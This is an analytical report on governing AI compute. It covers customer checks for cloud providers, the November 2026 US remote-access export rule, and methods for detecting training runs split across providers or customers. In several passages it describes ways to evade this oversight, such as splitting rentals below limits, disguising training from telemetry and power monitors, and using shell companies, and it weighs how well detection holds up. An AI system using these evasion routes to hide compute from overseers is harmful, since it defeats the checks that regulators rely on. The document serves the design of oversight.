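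In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme for compute providers. The government would set a threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers and adjust it as technology changed. Above the threshold, providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim saw renting compute as having an advantage over selling chips, because a provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and cut off access at any time, while a seller can't take back a chip.

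In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. According to CNAS, no such duty was in force by June 2026. By then, the president had revoked the executive order on which the AI training requirement was based.

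According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in May 2025 that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military intelligence work. A red flag obliges an exporter to investigate further, but BIS did not specify how much training was too much.

The January 2026 policy on selling chips to China, published in the Federal Register, went further by making customer checks a condition of the licence. The Chinese buyer must run "rigorous" checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. That condition would do little to stop the three buyers with 70,000 chips each from training one model together. Each would be screening its two partners, who may not count as unauthorised because the government has approved them as buyers.

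### What a check can find

If a Singaporean start-up wants to rent 400 H100 chips, the data centre can ask for its registration papers, the names of its owners and directors, the source of its money, a description of the work, and the clients it will serve. The data centre would have reason to ask more questions if it learned that the start-up was two months old, that a company in Shanghai owned it, or that a third company would pay the bills.

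The data centre would probably not learn that a second start-up, with different owners, is renting another 400 chips at a nearby data centre for the same model. The first start-up's papers need not mention this, and the operator has no right to question another data centre's customer. The first start-up's answers also describe only what it intends on the day it signs, and it may change its plans or take on a partner a month later.

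A dishonest customer can lie, but a written lie is useful to an investigator. If a start-up declares that it works alone and an employee later produces a joint training schedule, it is much easier to prove that the declaration was false than to prove what the partnership was for. This may be the main value of checks against hidden groups, although it helps only after someone has found other evidence.

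### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters of advanced AI chips, or of servers that contain them, to get a licence if they know the hardware will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). Companies are restricted by where they are headquartered, and the restriction covers Macau and about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

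The duty continues after the sale. An operator in Malaysia might buy 5,000 chips for local banks, with any licence the sale needs, and a year later rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Although no chip has moved, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs permission. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that this applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original export. According to Katten, sellers who ship without a licence must warn their buyers in writing.

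US export law normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but a seller who knows that the chips in a product are meant for a restricted use can't rely on that exemption.

BIS did not convert the limit into numbers of chips. National Law Review (2026) did so from manufacturers' performance figures:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that pass the limit |
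|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit of 758 H100s is small by the standards of frontier AI. A customer with 757 would need more than a year at 40 percent of peak speed to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much. Under the May 2025 guidance, exporters were to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s and their servers draw about one megawatt.

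The limit is low enough that a restricted company can't train a competitive frontier model in one data centre without a licence. But a low limit gives customers a reason to split their rentals, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how the operator adds them up.

### Two customers with 400 chips each

If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same data centre, each has access to a total processing performance (TPP) of about 6.3 million, and together they have about 12.7 million. Whether the operator needs a licence depends on whether the two amounts are counted together, which is unsettled.

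The wording gives some support to both answers. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in another. The rule defines aggregate TPP as a sum over a group of chips, but doesn't specify whose access to combine. Katten describe the limit as applying to a single restricted company's access, but advise operators to keep a running total for each "customer group". If that means a corporate group, the total would combine the access of sister companies but not of unrelated customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think that companies will have to measure aggregate TPP across their entire customer base.

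There are thus at least three ways to count, and they give different results:

| Restricted customers | Each company alone | Each corporate group | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company with 758 H100s | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Two subsidiaries of one parent, 400 each | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Two unrelated companies, 400 each | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| The same two companies in two unlinked data centres | No licence | No licence | No licence |

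If the limit applies to each company separately, one data centre could serve 20 restricted companies with 700 H100s each without any of them exceeding it. Together they would have 14,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about seven months at 40 percent of peak speed. A Chinese parent company could create all 20 itself. National Law Review quotes BIS as saying that it wants operators to ask about ownership so that companies can't avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Counting each subsidiary separately would fit badly with that aim.

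If all restricted customers count together, splitting a rental within one data centre doesn't avoid the limit, and nobody has to prove that the customers cooperated. But an operator with one Chinese customer at 400 chips could then rent only 357 more to all other restricted companies. A customer's service could be in breach because of a second customer it had never heard of. Once the total passed 12 million, the operator would know that it needed a licence but not whether the two companies were partners.

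Counting by corporate group is a reasonable compromise for subsidiaries, but it misses independent companies that train a model together. To count them together, the supplier would have to argue that each partner's work is "for" the other. BIS could settle the matter by combining customers who have a common parent or work on the same model, which would be close to an agreement test. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the aggregation method as key subjects for comment. In the meantime, a cautious operator will probably count all the partners together, since applying for an unneeded licence is better than risking a violation.

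BIS's decision does not affect the last row of the table. A single company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, for a total of 7,000 chips or about 111 million TPP, and all ten operators could truthfully report that they were below the limit.

### Links between sites and between customers

BIS closes part of this gap by counting data centres as one if they are linked physically or digitally. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by placing 400 chips in each of two cities and running one job across both. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted customers from the rest. That would make the restricted share easier to measure, but an operator could also cut the links between sites just to bring each one below the limit.

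The outcome is less clear when the customer links the sites. A company might rent from two rival operators and use its own software to run one training job across both. Neither operator would have built the connection, and neither could easily see it. Customer checks reveal such a job only if the customer discloses it, so finding it otherwise takes technical evidence.

Operators also have to consider their customers' customers. BIS counts those who train a model for a restricted company, take part in training one, or supply the company with one. This wording can cover a partnership between companies of different nationalities. If a Japanese and a Chinese company each rented 400 chips to train a model for the Chinese company, all 800 would arguably count, which would put them over the limit.

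Supplying a model is a much looser connection. A Japanese developer might rent 5,000 chips, train a translation model and sell it to thousands of businesses, including a Chinese retailer. The developer would then have provided a model to a restricted company, but it would be odd to treat all 5,000 chips as the retailer's. BIS would do better to look at who commissioned the model and who can direct its training.

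Operators will have to change their contracts to learn about such arrangements. Katten recommends that customers state what they will use the chips for, including any model training. It also recommends that the contract forbid resale and use by restricted companies, and let the operator audit the customer and suspend the service. A right to audit would at least let an operator investigate a suspicion about two customers, which it otherwise could not do without their consent.

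### When the data centre will not answer

A chip seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which could give it a reason to avoid finding out. BIS has tried to remove that incentive by requiring the seller to obtain enough information about how the data centre checks its own customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use. The seller then has to resolve the doubt before it ships or apply for a licence.

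Under the rule, an operator that doesn't know its customers is in the same position as one that refuses to name them. This matters most for capacity sold through brokers, where the operator may see only the broker's name. The operator has a commercial reason to press the broker for its customers' names, because without them it may not get its next delivery of chips.

The presumption only applies when a data centre doesn't answer, though, so a false answer may cause the seller less trouble than no answer. A data centre could send a list that names local shell companies in place of all its restricted customers. A seller who saw no other warning signs might then ship without a licence. Someone would have to compare the list with company registers, payments or the customers' actual premises to catch the lie. A large manufacturer can pay for these checks, but it may be reluctant to do them because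 it wants to make the sale.

BIS wants data centres to ask who controls their customers, which goes further than the headquarters test. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day describes the licence requirement as covering access for companies that restricted parties own or control, while BIS's own summary refers only to headquarters and ultimate parents. An operator may therefore find that a Chinese fund controls a Dutch customer and still be unsure whether the licence requirement applies to that customer's chips. Asking about control is still useful to investigators, because a shared controller is one of the few ties between customers that a check can reveal, even when it doesn't affect whether a licence is required.

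### The older test of majority use

The older control, from 2023, applies to restricted companies that use more than half of a data centre's computing power. According to Holland & Knight, BIS interprets it as also covering chips that such a company buys, directly or indirectly.

The older test has no minimum size. A Chinese company that uses 60 of a data centre's 100 H100s is the main user, even though those 60 chips total less than 1 million TPP. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a Chinese company could use 4,000 without being the main user, but those chips total about 63 million TPP, which exceeds the new limit. Together, the two tests cover small sites that mostly serve one restricted company and large sites where such a company is one of many tenants.

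How the rule applies depends on what the 50 percent is a percentage of. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) points to bare-metal servers, which a customer rents whole and runs with its own software. A Chinese company that rents ten of a data centre's thousand servers uses 1 percent of the building's capacity but 100 percent of those ten machines. Steptoe thinks the rule may put such rentals in doubt.

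BIS claims the older control always had this meaning and encourages companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the claim contestable. According to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the claim conflicts with advice on rented computing power that BIS gave in 2009 and confirmed in 2014. Katten advises operators to speak to a lawyer before they disclose anything. Self-reports could give BIS a useful record of who rented chips from whom over three years, but an operator that believes it broke no rule has little reason to report itself.

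### Exclusions and deadlines

Computing power needs no licence if a restricted company uses it only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The system may rank, filter or suggest content but not generate it. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, naming the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it made. A Chinese retailer could rent 5,000 H100s, more than six times the usual limit, as long as it never used them to train a chatbot. An operator would need some view of the customer's work to confirm this.

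Katten found a contradiction in the rule. The text of the rule excludes recommender systems, but the introduction lets operators who serve them continue for 90 days before they need a licence. Anyone who plans to rely on the exclusion should check with BIS first.

The new rule does not cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review concludes that a restricted company's remote use of chips in Virginia does not fall under the rule, because the chips have not left the country. A data centre in Malaysia therefore faces questions about its customers that one in Virginia does not. Data centres that American companies operate abroad are not exempt.

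Deliveries of advanced chips to five countries now need a licence, and Holland & Knight lists a sixth, the United Arab Emirates. Suppliers who use the exemption for American-owned buyers in the five countries must report each month. According to National Law Review, these reports include the parties, their ultimate parents, other end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date.

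Operators who already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that applying by then is not enough. BIS has not defined "significant volume", though WilmerHale think it probably means the same 12 million. Shipments already under way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

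### Who can compare the answers

The rule will produce many records about who rents AI chips outside the United States, most of them held by the sellers. Each seller must be ready to show BIS what it learned about a data centre's checks, but nobody has to match one seller's records against another's.

The reports that go to BIS automatically cover two rather unpromising groups: buyers in the five countries whose parent companies are American, and restricted companies that rent chips for shopping recommendations. A Chinese company with 700 chips at each of ten data centres would appear in neither set of reports, and its name would be in the separate files of ten operators and perhaps three or four chip sellers.

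BIS could find that company by asking the sellers for all their records and searching for repeated names, parents, directors or bank accounts. This would be fairly simple if the company used its own name. Separate companies with a secret agreement would be much harder to connect, since their records might have nothing in common, and searching for weaker similarities would produce many false matches, as any large comparison of customers does. Still, the search would cost little compared with the checks themselves, and it seems a missed opportunity that the rule doesn't assign it to anyone.

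Governments that host the data centres could supply figures that don't depend on the operators' customers. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If an operator has imported 5,000 chips and its customer list accounts for 3,000, an official can ask what the other 2,000 are used for. Such governments have a reason to cooperate, because BIS is watching for countries that tolerate evasion and has mentioned import restrictions and tighter export controls as possible responses.

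### The Megaspeed case

In November 2026 The Vanguard USA, relaying TechCrunch, wrote that the US government had reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed, a customer of Nvidia, on an entity list. This second-hand report does not establish that Megaspeed supplied chips or computing power to anyone unlawfully, or that Nvidia overlooked something. The case may turn out to be an early test of sellers' checks, but too little is known to treat it as one yet.

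Even after a formal listing, judging how well the checks worked would require knowing what Nvidia asked, what Megaspeed answered, and which answers later proved false. If Megaspeed gave false answers that a company register would have exposed, the checks failed. If officials relied on intelligence that no supplier could have obtained, the case would mainly show that customer checks can't replace an investigation.

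### The dispute over cloud controls

Recent history supports the view that restricting chip sales but not rentals is inconsistent. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of importers of American AI chips as Washington tightened its controls on sales to China, and new data centres in those countries served Chinese customers from outside China.

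The most serious objection is that American officials could lose visibility. A company that rents from a law-abiding data centre leaves contracts, invoices and usage records, and the operator can cut off its access, which is why Egan and Heim valued renting. If the rule drives that company to smuggled or domestic chips, officials lose both the records and the ability to cut off access. One reply is that officials had little visibility before the rule, because operators held the records and BIS had no regular way to see them. BIS has also promised to review applications case by case, and it could license a large rental on condition that the operator report on its use. The objection will be stronger if BIS refuses nearly all applicants.

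Allied countries bear much of the cost of complying. The limit exempts small rentals, and Katten point out that data centres in Europe, for example, can keep serving ordinary customers with American chips. But an operator with 1,000 customers can't tell which are restricted without asking all of them. Even a data centre with no Chinese business therefore has to build a screening system and be ready to show the results to a foreign supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect the rule to be onerous in practice. Large cloud companies can spread the expense over many customers, but a small operator may decide to turn away anyone with an Asian parent company, restricted or not, which would be bad for countries that the US wants to keep as customers.

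Privacy is a related worry, since a data centre's customer list is a commercial secret and chip sellers may also do business with its competitors. Depending on how BIS interprets "sufficient information", a seller could perhaps rely on a certificate from an independent auditor who has examined the list, instead of receiving the names. The drawback is that coalitions would remain hard to detect, because names held by ten different auditors are no easier to compare than names held by ten operators.

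Customers may also go elsewhere. They could rent inside the United States, split their rentals among small, unlinked data centres, or switch to Chinese chips. Renting inside the United States would worry American officials least, because they can demand records from a company there even if it had no duty to check its customers. Chinese chips carry some legal risk. Mondaq reports that BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US rules, though this may not much deter a company inside China. Splitting rentals would hinder the search for coalitions most. The customer would lose some efficiency, but could replace one visible rental of 7,000 chips with ten unremarkable ones.

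The checks seem worth having for large rentals by companies that use their own names, which officials could not routinely see before. The case for using them to find groups that hide is weaker, but it would improve if BIS compared records across suppliers.

### Whether the rule has a legal basis

The rule may not survive in its present form. The export control law of 2018 lets BIS regulate the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip receives none of these. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule, because BIS now appears to be regulating a service, often one that one foreign company provides to another.

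The parts closest to ordinary export control look safest from legal challenge. When a seller ships chips from the United States and knows what the data centre will do with them, BIS is applying a condition to an export, as it often does. Its legal case looks weaker when it treats a new rental contract as a "transfer" of chips that haven't moved for a year. If a court rejected only that part, sellers would still have to ask about customers before a delivery, but an operator could change its customers afterwards without permission.

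Congress could remove the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips and other technology through the cloud. BIS argued for the bill, and its opponents in court would surely cite that as evidence that it doesn't already have the power. According to WilmerHale, the bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law by 18 November 2026. If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

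## Finding one training run spread over several customers or providers

A company that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres stays below the November 2026 limit at every one. Someone has to check what the chips are doing and compare the results across data centres to discover that all 7,000 are training one model. The forum post *flop around and find out llm training workload size* notes that the training thresholds in European and Californian law rely on developers' own reports instead.

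Splitting a training run across customers or providers is a form of structuring, like keeping bank deposits to $9,000 to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold. If one customer uses several providers, no provider has all the records. A single provider serving several customers has all the records but must work out which ones belong to the same run.

### What a single provider can see

Heim and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward for a provider to detect a run spread over its own data centres, because it sees all the infrastructure and all the customer's usage. Suppose a customer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP at a provider's site in Ohio, 3.5 × 10^25 in Ireland and 3 × 10^25 in Singapore. The provider can add these up and see that the total exceeds a threshold of 10^26. If three rival companies each owned one of the sites, each would see less than half the threshold.

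Network traffic could give the rivals a clue. The Ohio provider might notice that its customer sends two terabytes to the same outside address every night. It could look up which company owns the address, but not which of that company's customers is using it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that data volumes and addresses might expose a run hosted by several providers at once, though this will be hard unless the providers share information.

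Heim and colleagues also argue that structuring becomes impractical for the largest models. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last one. If a government sets its threshold slightly above current models, a developer would have to split the next one among more than ten providers, and few providers have enough chips. This makes structuring less of a concern for frontier models, but a developer could still split a training run slightly above the threshold between two providers. The argument also doesn't apply to the November 2026 limit, because many smaller cloud companies could supply 700 chips.

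### Signals in a provider's records

Providers collect a lot of technical data to bill customers and keep their machines running. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers in 2023 and 2024 and found that they often already used this data to understand their customers' workloads (computing tasks such as training a model or answering users' questions).

| Signal | What it suggests | Other explanations |
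|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Tens of thousands of linked AI chips point to large-scale training | A popular chatbot may need as many |
| Hours rented | With the chips' speed, the most compute that the customer could have used | The customer ran many small jobs or left chips idle |
| Traffic between machines | Regular patterns show machines working on the same task | Scientific simulations also exchange data |
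| Traffic to and from outside | Usually low during training; a steady flow to another data centre may indicate a shared run | Backups or copied datasets |
| How busy the chips are | Constant heavy use fits training | Other long calculations |
| Power draw | Rises with the amount of work and may follow the rhythm of training | Other repetitive work |
| Timing | Jobs that repeatedly pause and resume together may depend on one another | Both customers run jobs when prices are low |

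According to Heim and colleagues, customers can hardly falsify the billing records, but they could alter some of the technical signals by accepting worse performance.

A provider can train a program to classify workloads from these signals. Earlier classifiers reached about 95 percent accuracy, but mostly on jobs the researchers ran themselves on a few types of hardware. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if mistakes lead to reports to a regulator.

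Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a classifier could detect training runs deliberately disguised as other work. The classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia chips supply every second, including power, temperature and memory use, and needs no access to the model or its data. They ran about 1,400 jobs on nine chip models, including 421 disguised training runs. The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate overall and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of jobs that were not training, which would be about 300 false alarms for a provider with 10,000 such jobs.

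They then tested the classifier on each family of disguises after leaving that family out of its training data. Its average accuracy was 95.2 percent, or 92.2 percent once they included disguises designed by studying earlier versions of the classifier. It detected less than 90 percent of the disguised training in five of the 20 families. These results are encouraging, but the tests used at most eight data-centre chips at a time. It is uncertain how well the results apply to a cluster of 10,000 chips, or to a cluster that hosts only part of a run.

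A power meter can be used to check for training without relying on readings from the chips. In most large training runs, the chips repeatedly calculate and then exchange results, so a site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations where the training wasn't disguised, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, close to the theoretical best.

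One of the eight tested disguises worked, hiding training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method caught at least 87 percent of the runs using that disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent. Long monitoring periods are therefore much more informative than spot checks, although the evidence so far comes from simulated power data.

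Both methods can indicate that a site is training a model, but neither is designed to establish whether two sites are training the same one.

### A method for adding up the parts

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to combine the evidence. They distinguish three forms of structuring:

- sequential jobs, in which each continues training the model from the previous one;
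- disaggregated jobs, which run at the same time and regularly exchange updates;
- masked jobs, which look like something other than training.

Their method first classifies individual jobs. If the customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise, the provider checks the job's total operations, operations per second, and connection speed between machines against a threshold for each. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, a job above one or two as potentially training, and a job below all three as something else. Because a job may be part of a larger run, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for total operations at 10^24 where the law's threshold is 10^26.

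The provider then adds up the compute used by a customer's training and potential training jobs that ran one after another. It does the same for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data, and for combinations of both. It flags the customer for inspection if any total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the jobs' combined speed is high enough to reach that threshold within three or four years. The time limit reflects Seferis and Fist's assumption that a developer won't wait that long for a model.

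Much of the detection depends on the speed test. To perform 10^26 operations in three years, a customer needs an average of about 10^18 per second, roughly the peak speed of 1,070 H100s. A customer who splits the work into 50 consecutive jobs still needs that speed, so splitting it this way doesn't evade the test. But the test would also flag many customers who never intended to train a frontier model. By the end of 2025, enough AI chips were running to supply more than 10,000 customers of this size, though a few companies control most of those chips. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections to avoid missing a dangerous run, and they expect few companies to be affected, but a speed threshold this low could affect many.

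The test for simultaneous jobs is based on how much data training normally moves between sites. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the sites exchange a full copy after each of 100,000 updates, they send 200,000 terabytes. Seferis and Fist would set the threshold a few orders of magnitude below the expected amount, for instance at 200 terabytes. Newer training methods have reduced communication about 500-fold in small experiments, but the same reduction here would still leave 400 terabytes, which is above that threshold.

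### What the method depends on

Seferis and Fist argue for their method but did not test it on real or simulated workloads. They claim that disguising a job can only add activity to it, because the model still needs the same compute. They also claim that splitting a run over time doesn't reduce its speed, and that simultaneous jobs have to exchange a lot of data. The last claim is the least secure. They cite experiments with models of up to a billion parameters, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have since trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if parts of a frontier model could be trained almost independently.

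They also make five assumptions about providers and developers.

| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training | Investigators have many more records to collect and compare |
| Providers can measure each job's compute, speed and traffic | They can't sort the jobs or calculate a total |
| Providers know who their customers are | One customer's jobs may appear to belong to several |
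| Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body | Each provider adds up only its own part |
| Developers want a model within about 18 months | A slow run may not trigger the speed test |

The assumption that providers report to each other is the furthest from being true. Seferis and Fist say that this reporting happens only partially and that the main obstacle is political. Rahman and Tajdari stress that comparing providers' records is useless unless each provider can recognise training on its own chips.

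The method adds up the jobs of one identified customer, so it also fails when a training run is split among several customers. If three companies each train a model for a month and pass it on, the method produces three separate totals. Applying the sequential test to all customers at once would not solve this, because it would also combine the jobs of unrelated companies that happened to train one after another. Someone has to find a link between the three companies before adding their totals together.

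Network traffic can link customers to the same training run. If two customers' machines exchange hundreds of terabytes on a regular schedule, a provider has good reason to ask whether they are sharing one, even if they have different owners and pay from different banks. A single transfer of a finished model is weaker evidence, since a two-terabyte file could equally be a dataset.

The research organisation RAND used a game-theoretic model to analyse the contest between developers and those who monitor them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that RAND recommended combining compute-based detection with other methods, such as know-your-customer checks. Combining them makes sense because a contract or a shared director can connect companies whose technical records look unrelated.

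Another approach is to have the chips count the operations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a system in which the FLOP total for a result includes operations on the chip that produced it and on the other chips that supplied its data. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and passes it to another, which adds 5 × 10^25, the final model's total would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, even if nobody knew in advance that the companies were partners.

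The system could also impose a delay. If a run had to stop at 10^26 FLOP and wait three months before resuming, reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months. But the system would have to detect when data from outside contains the results of earlier training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such devices as being at the research stage and cites an estimate that making them physically secure could take several years. The forum post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even accurate totals won't stop covert AI development on their own.

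### Comparing records without exposing customers

Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could send their reports to a central body with codes in place of customers' names. Providers might calculate each code from the company's registration number using a shared secret key, so that a company gets the same code from every provider. If three providers reported 4, 3.5 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP under one code, the central body would see that the total exceeded the 10^26 threshold and ask for the name. Customers who stayed below the threshold would remain anonymous.

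This would find one company at several providers, but partners with separate registrations would have separate codes. To look for partners, the central body would need more detailed reports, with information such as coded owners and payers and the network addresses each job exchanged data with. The Ohio provider's report of two terabytes sent every night might then match an Irish provider's report of two terabytes received every night. The central body could ask both providers about the customers before learning either name. Such reporting goes well beyond the scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, under which providers report only customers who match a "high-risk" profile.

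If providers don't trust a central body with their figures, they can calculate the total together without revealing them. Each provider splits its figure into random pieces that add up to the original, keeps one piece and sends the others to its rivals. The figures in this table are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| | True figure | Piece for provider 1 | Piece for provider 2 | Piece for provider 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
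| Provider 1 | 40 | 12 | 71 | −43 |
| Provider 2 | 35 | −20 | 5 | 50 |
| Provider 3 | 30 | 64 | −9 | −25 |
| Sum of pieces | 105 | 56 | 67 | −18 |

Each provider adds up the pieces it holds and announces the result. The results, 56, 67 and −18, sum to 105, or 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. No provider has seen another's original figure, though each can subtract its own from the total to learn the combined figure for the other two. More elaborate computation on encrypted data could show whether the total exceeds the threshold without revealing the total itself.

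The calculation doesn't check whether the figures are true, so inspectors would still have to audit some of them. Its designers also have to choose in advance what it computes. An investigator with a central database can follow an unexpected lead, such as a payer who appears in four unrelated files. This would be harder with encrypted records, which is the main argument for a central body despite the greater risk to customers' secrets.

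### Objections from competition and privacy law

Competition law gives rival providers good reason not to discuss who rents how many chips from them, because they could use the information to coordinate prices or divide up customers. Some large cloud companies also develop AI models, so they might learn from a competitor's rental records when its next model was coming. Heim and colleagues caution that any exchange of information has to take account of antitrust law and commercial secrets.

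A central public body would avoid much of this difficulty, because providers would report to it without learning about one another's customers. Heim and colleagues also expect oversight of compute providers to have little effect on competition, because it would apply only to customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Their view may be too optimistic for detecting structuring, which requires a much lower reporting threshold. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, a job of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million. Regulators could limit the burden by requiring only coded summaries for jobs of that size, and customers' names only once a combined total passed the legal threshold.

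Codes provide less privacy when there are few customers. If only one company in a country rents 30,000 chips, anyone in the industry can guess whose code appears next to that figure. The central body would therefore have to protect coded reports almost as carefully as a list of names.

Reporting across borders also raises privacy problems. The European Court of Justice has struck down two arrangements for transferring personal data from the EU to the US because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy. Customers may also fear that a foreign government will use an AI safety scheme to spy on them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based. This would ease the privacy problem, but if a run were split among customers in different countries, each government would receive reports on only part of it.

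Those governments would then need a way to compare reports. Heim and colleagues suggest as a model the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. They warn that governments agree less about AI risks than about organised crime, and that some may keep their rules lax to attract data centres. If even one country stayed outside the scheme, every total compiled from the reports could be incomplete.

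### Detecting dispersed hardware

Training across dispersed hardware weakens any rule that relies on finding large sites. Investigators can respond by tracking the chips themselves. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips this advanced in 2023. A registry could number each chip at the factory and record every later owner. Investigators could then look for chips that had disappeared from the records, or for many small purchases that ended up with the same owner.

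A trusted server could also help confirm a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within five milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 750 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Location checks could reveal chips in an undeclared building, but they wouldn't show what the chips were doing or who was working together.

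*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains the most detailed proposal for small sites. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI until it is safe. Under this agreement, countries would register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about one forty-seventh of the November 2026 limit. In April 2026, MIRI extended its definition of a monitored cluster to clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

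MIRI estimates that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, so the exact figures are uncertain. It seems plausible that the limit would make a secret run harder, since more sites mean more equipment to buy and more people who might reveal the run.

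MIRI expects such a run to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. It thinks nobody could guarantee that every technician would keep quiet, especially if the agreement protected and rewarded informers. Inspectors could also visit a suspicious site at short notice and look for evidence linking it to others. These arguments are strongest for a network built in secret after a global ban. Three companies that split a run among their ordinary data centres would need far fewer sites, and their technicians might see nothing unusual.

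Payments leave records in both cases. Renting 7,000 H100s for 90 days would cost about $30 million at $2 a chip-hour. Investigators could ask how a company with few sales can afford that, or whether ten customers at ten data centres pay from accounts funded by the same source. Bank records would be especially useful against partners who don't share a computing site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that officials can already analyse customs data to find intermediaries that help buyers evade export controls.

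*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) brings together many of these methods. It identifies six ways countries could verify each other's use of thousands of chips over several months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies.

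Under the technical approaches, inspectors would first use power sensors to estimate how much work a site had done and compare this with what its operator declared. They would then repeat samples of the declared work on computers they trusted. If two companies claimed to be training separate models, repeating the work might reveal that one had started from the other's weights, which would be much better evidence of a partnership than similar chip numbers or schedules.

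Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any of the six approaches could verify compliance on its own, and that using several would provide backup. But they expect the technical ones to remain possible to circumvent until researchers solve many problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Physical inspections are also possible now, though they need many staff and can't monitor a site continuously.

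This monitoring would give governments detailed knowledge of who is developing AI and where. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose secrets and concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They would also limit oversight to large-scale compute use to avoid intruding on smaller activities. That restriction is hard to apply to dispersed training, because inspectors may not know that a small site is part of a large run until they have examined it.

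## Finding linked accounts that draw on one model

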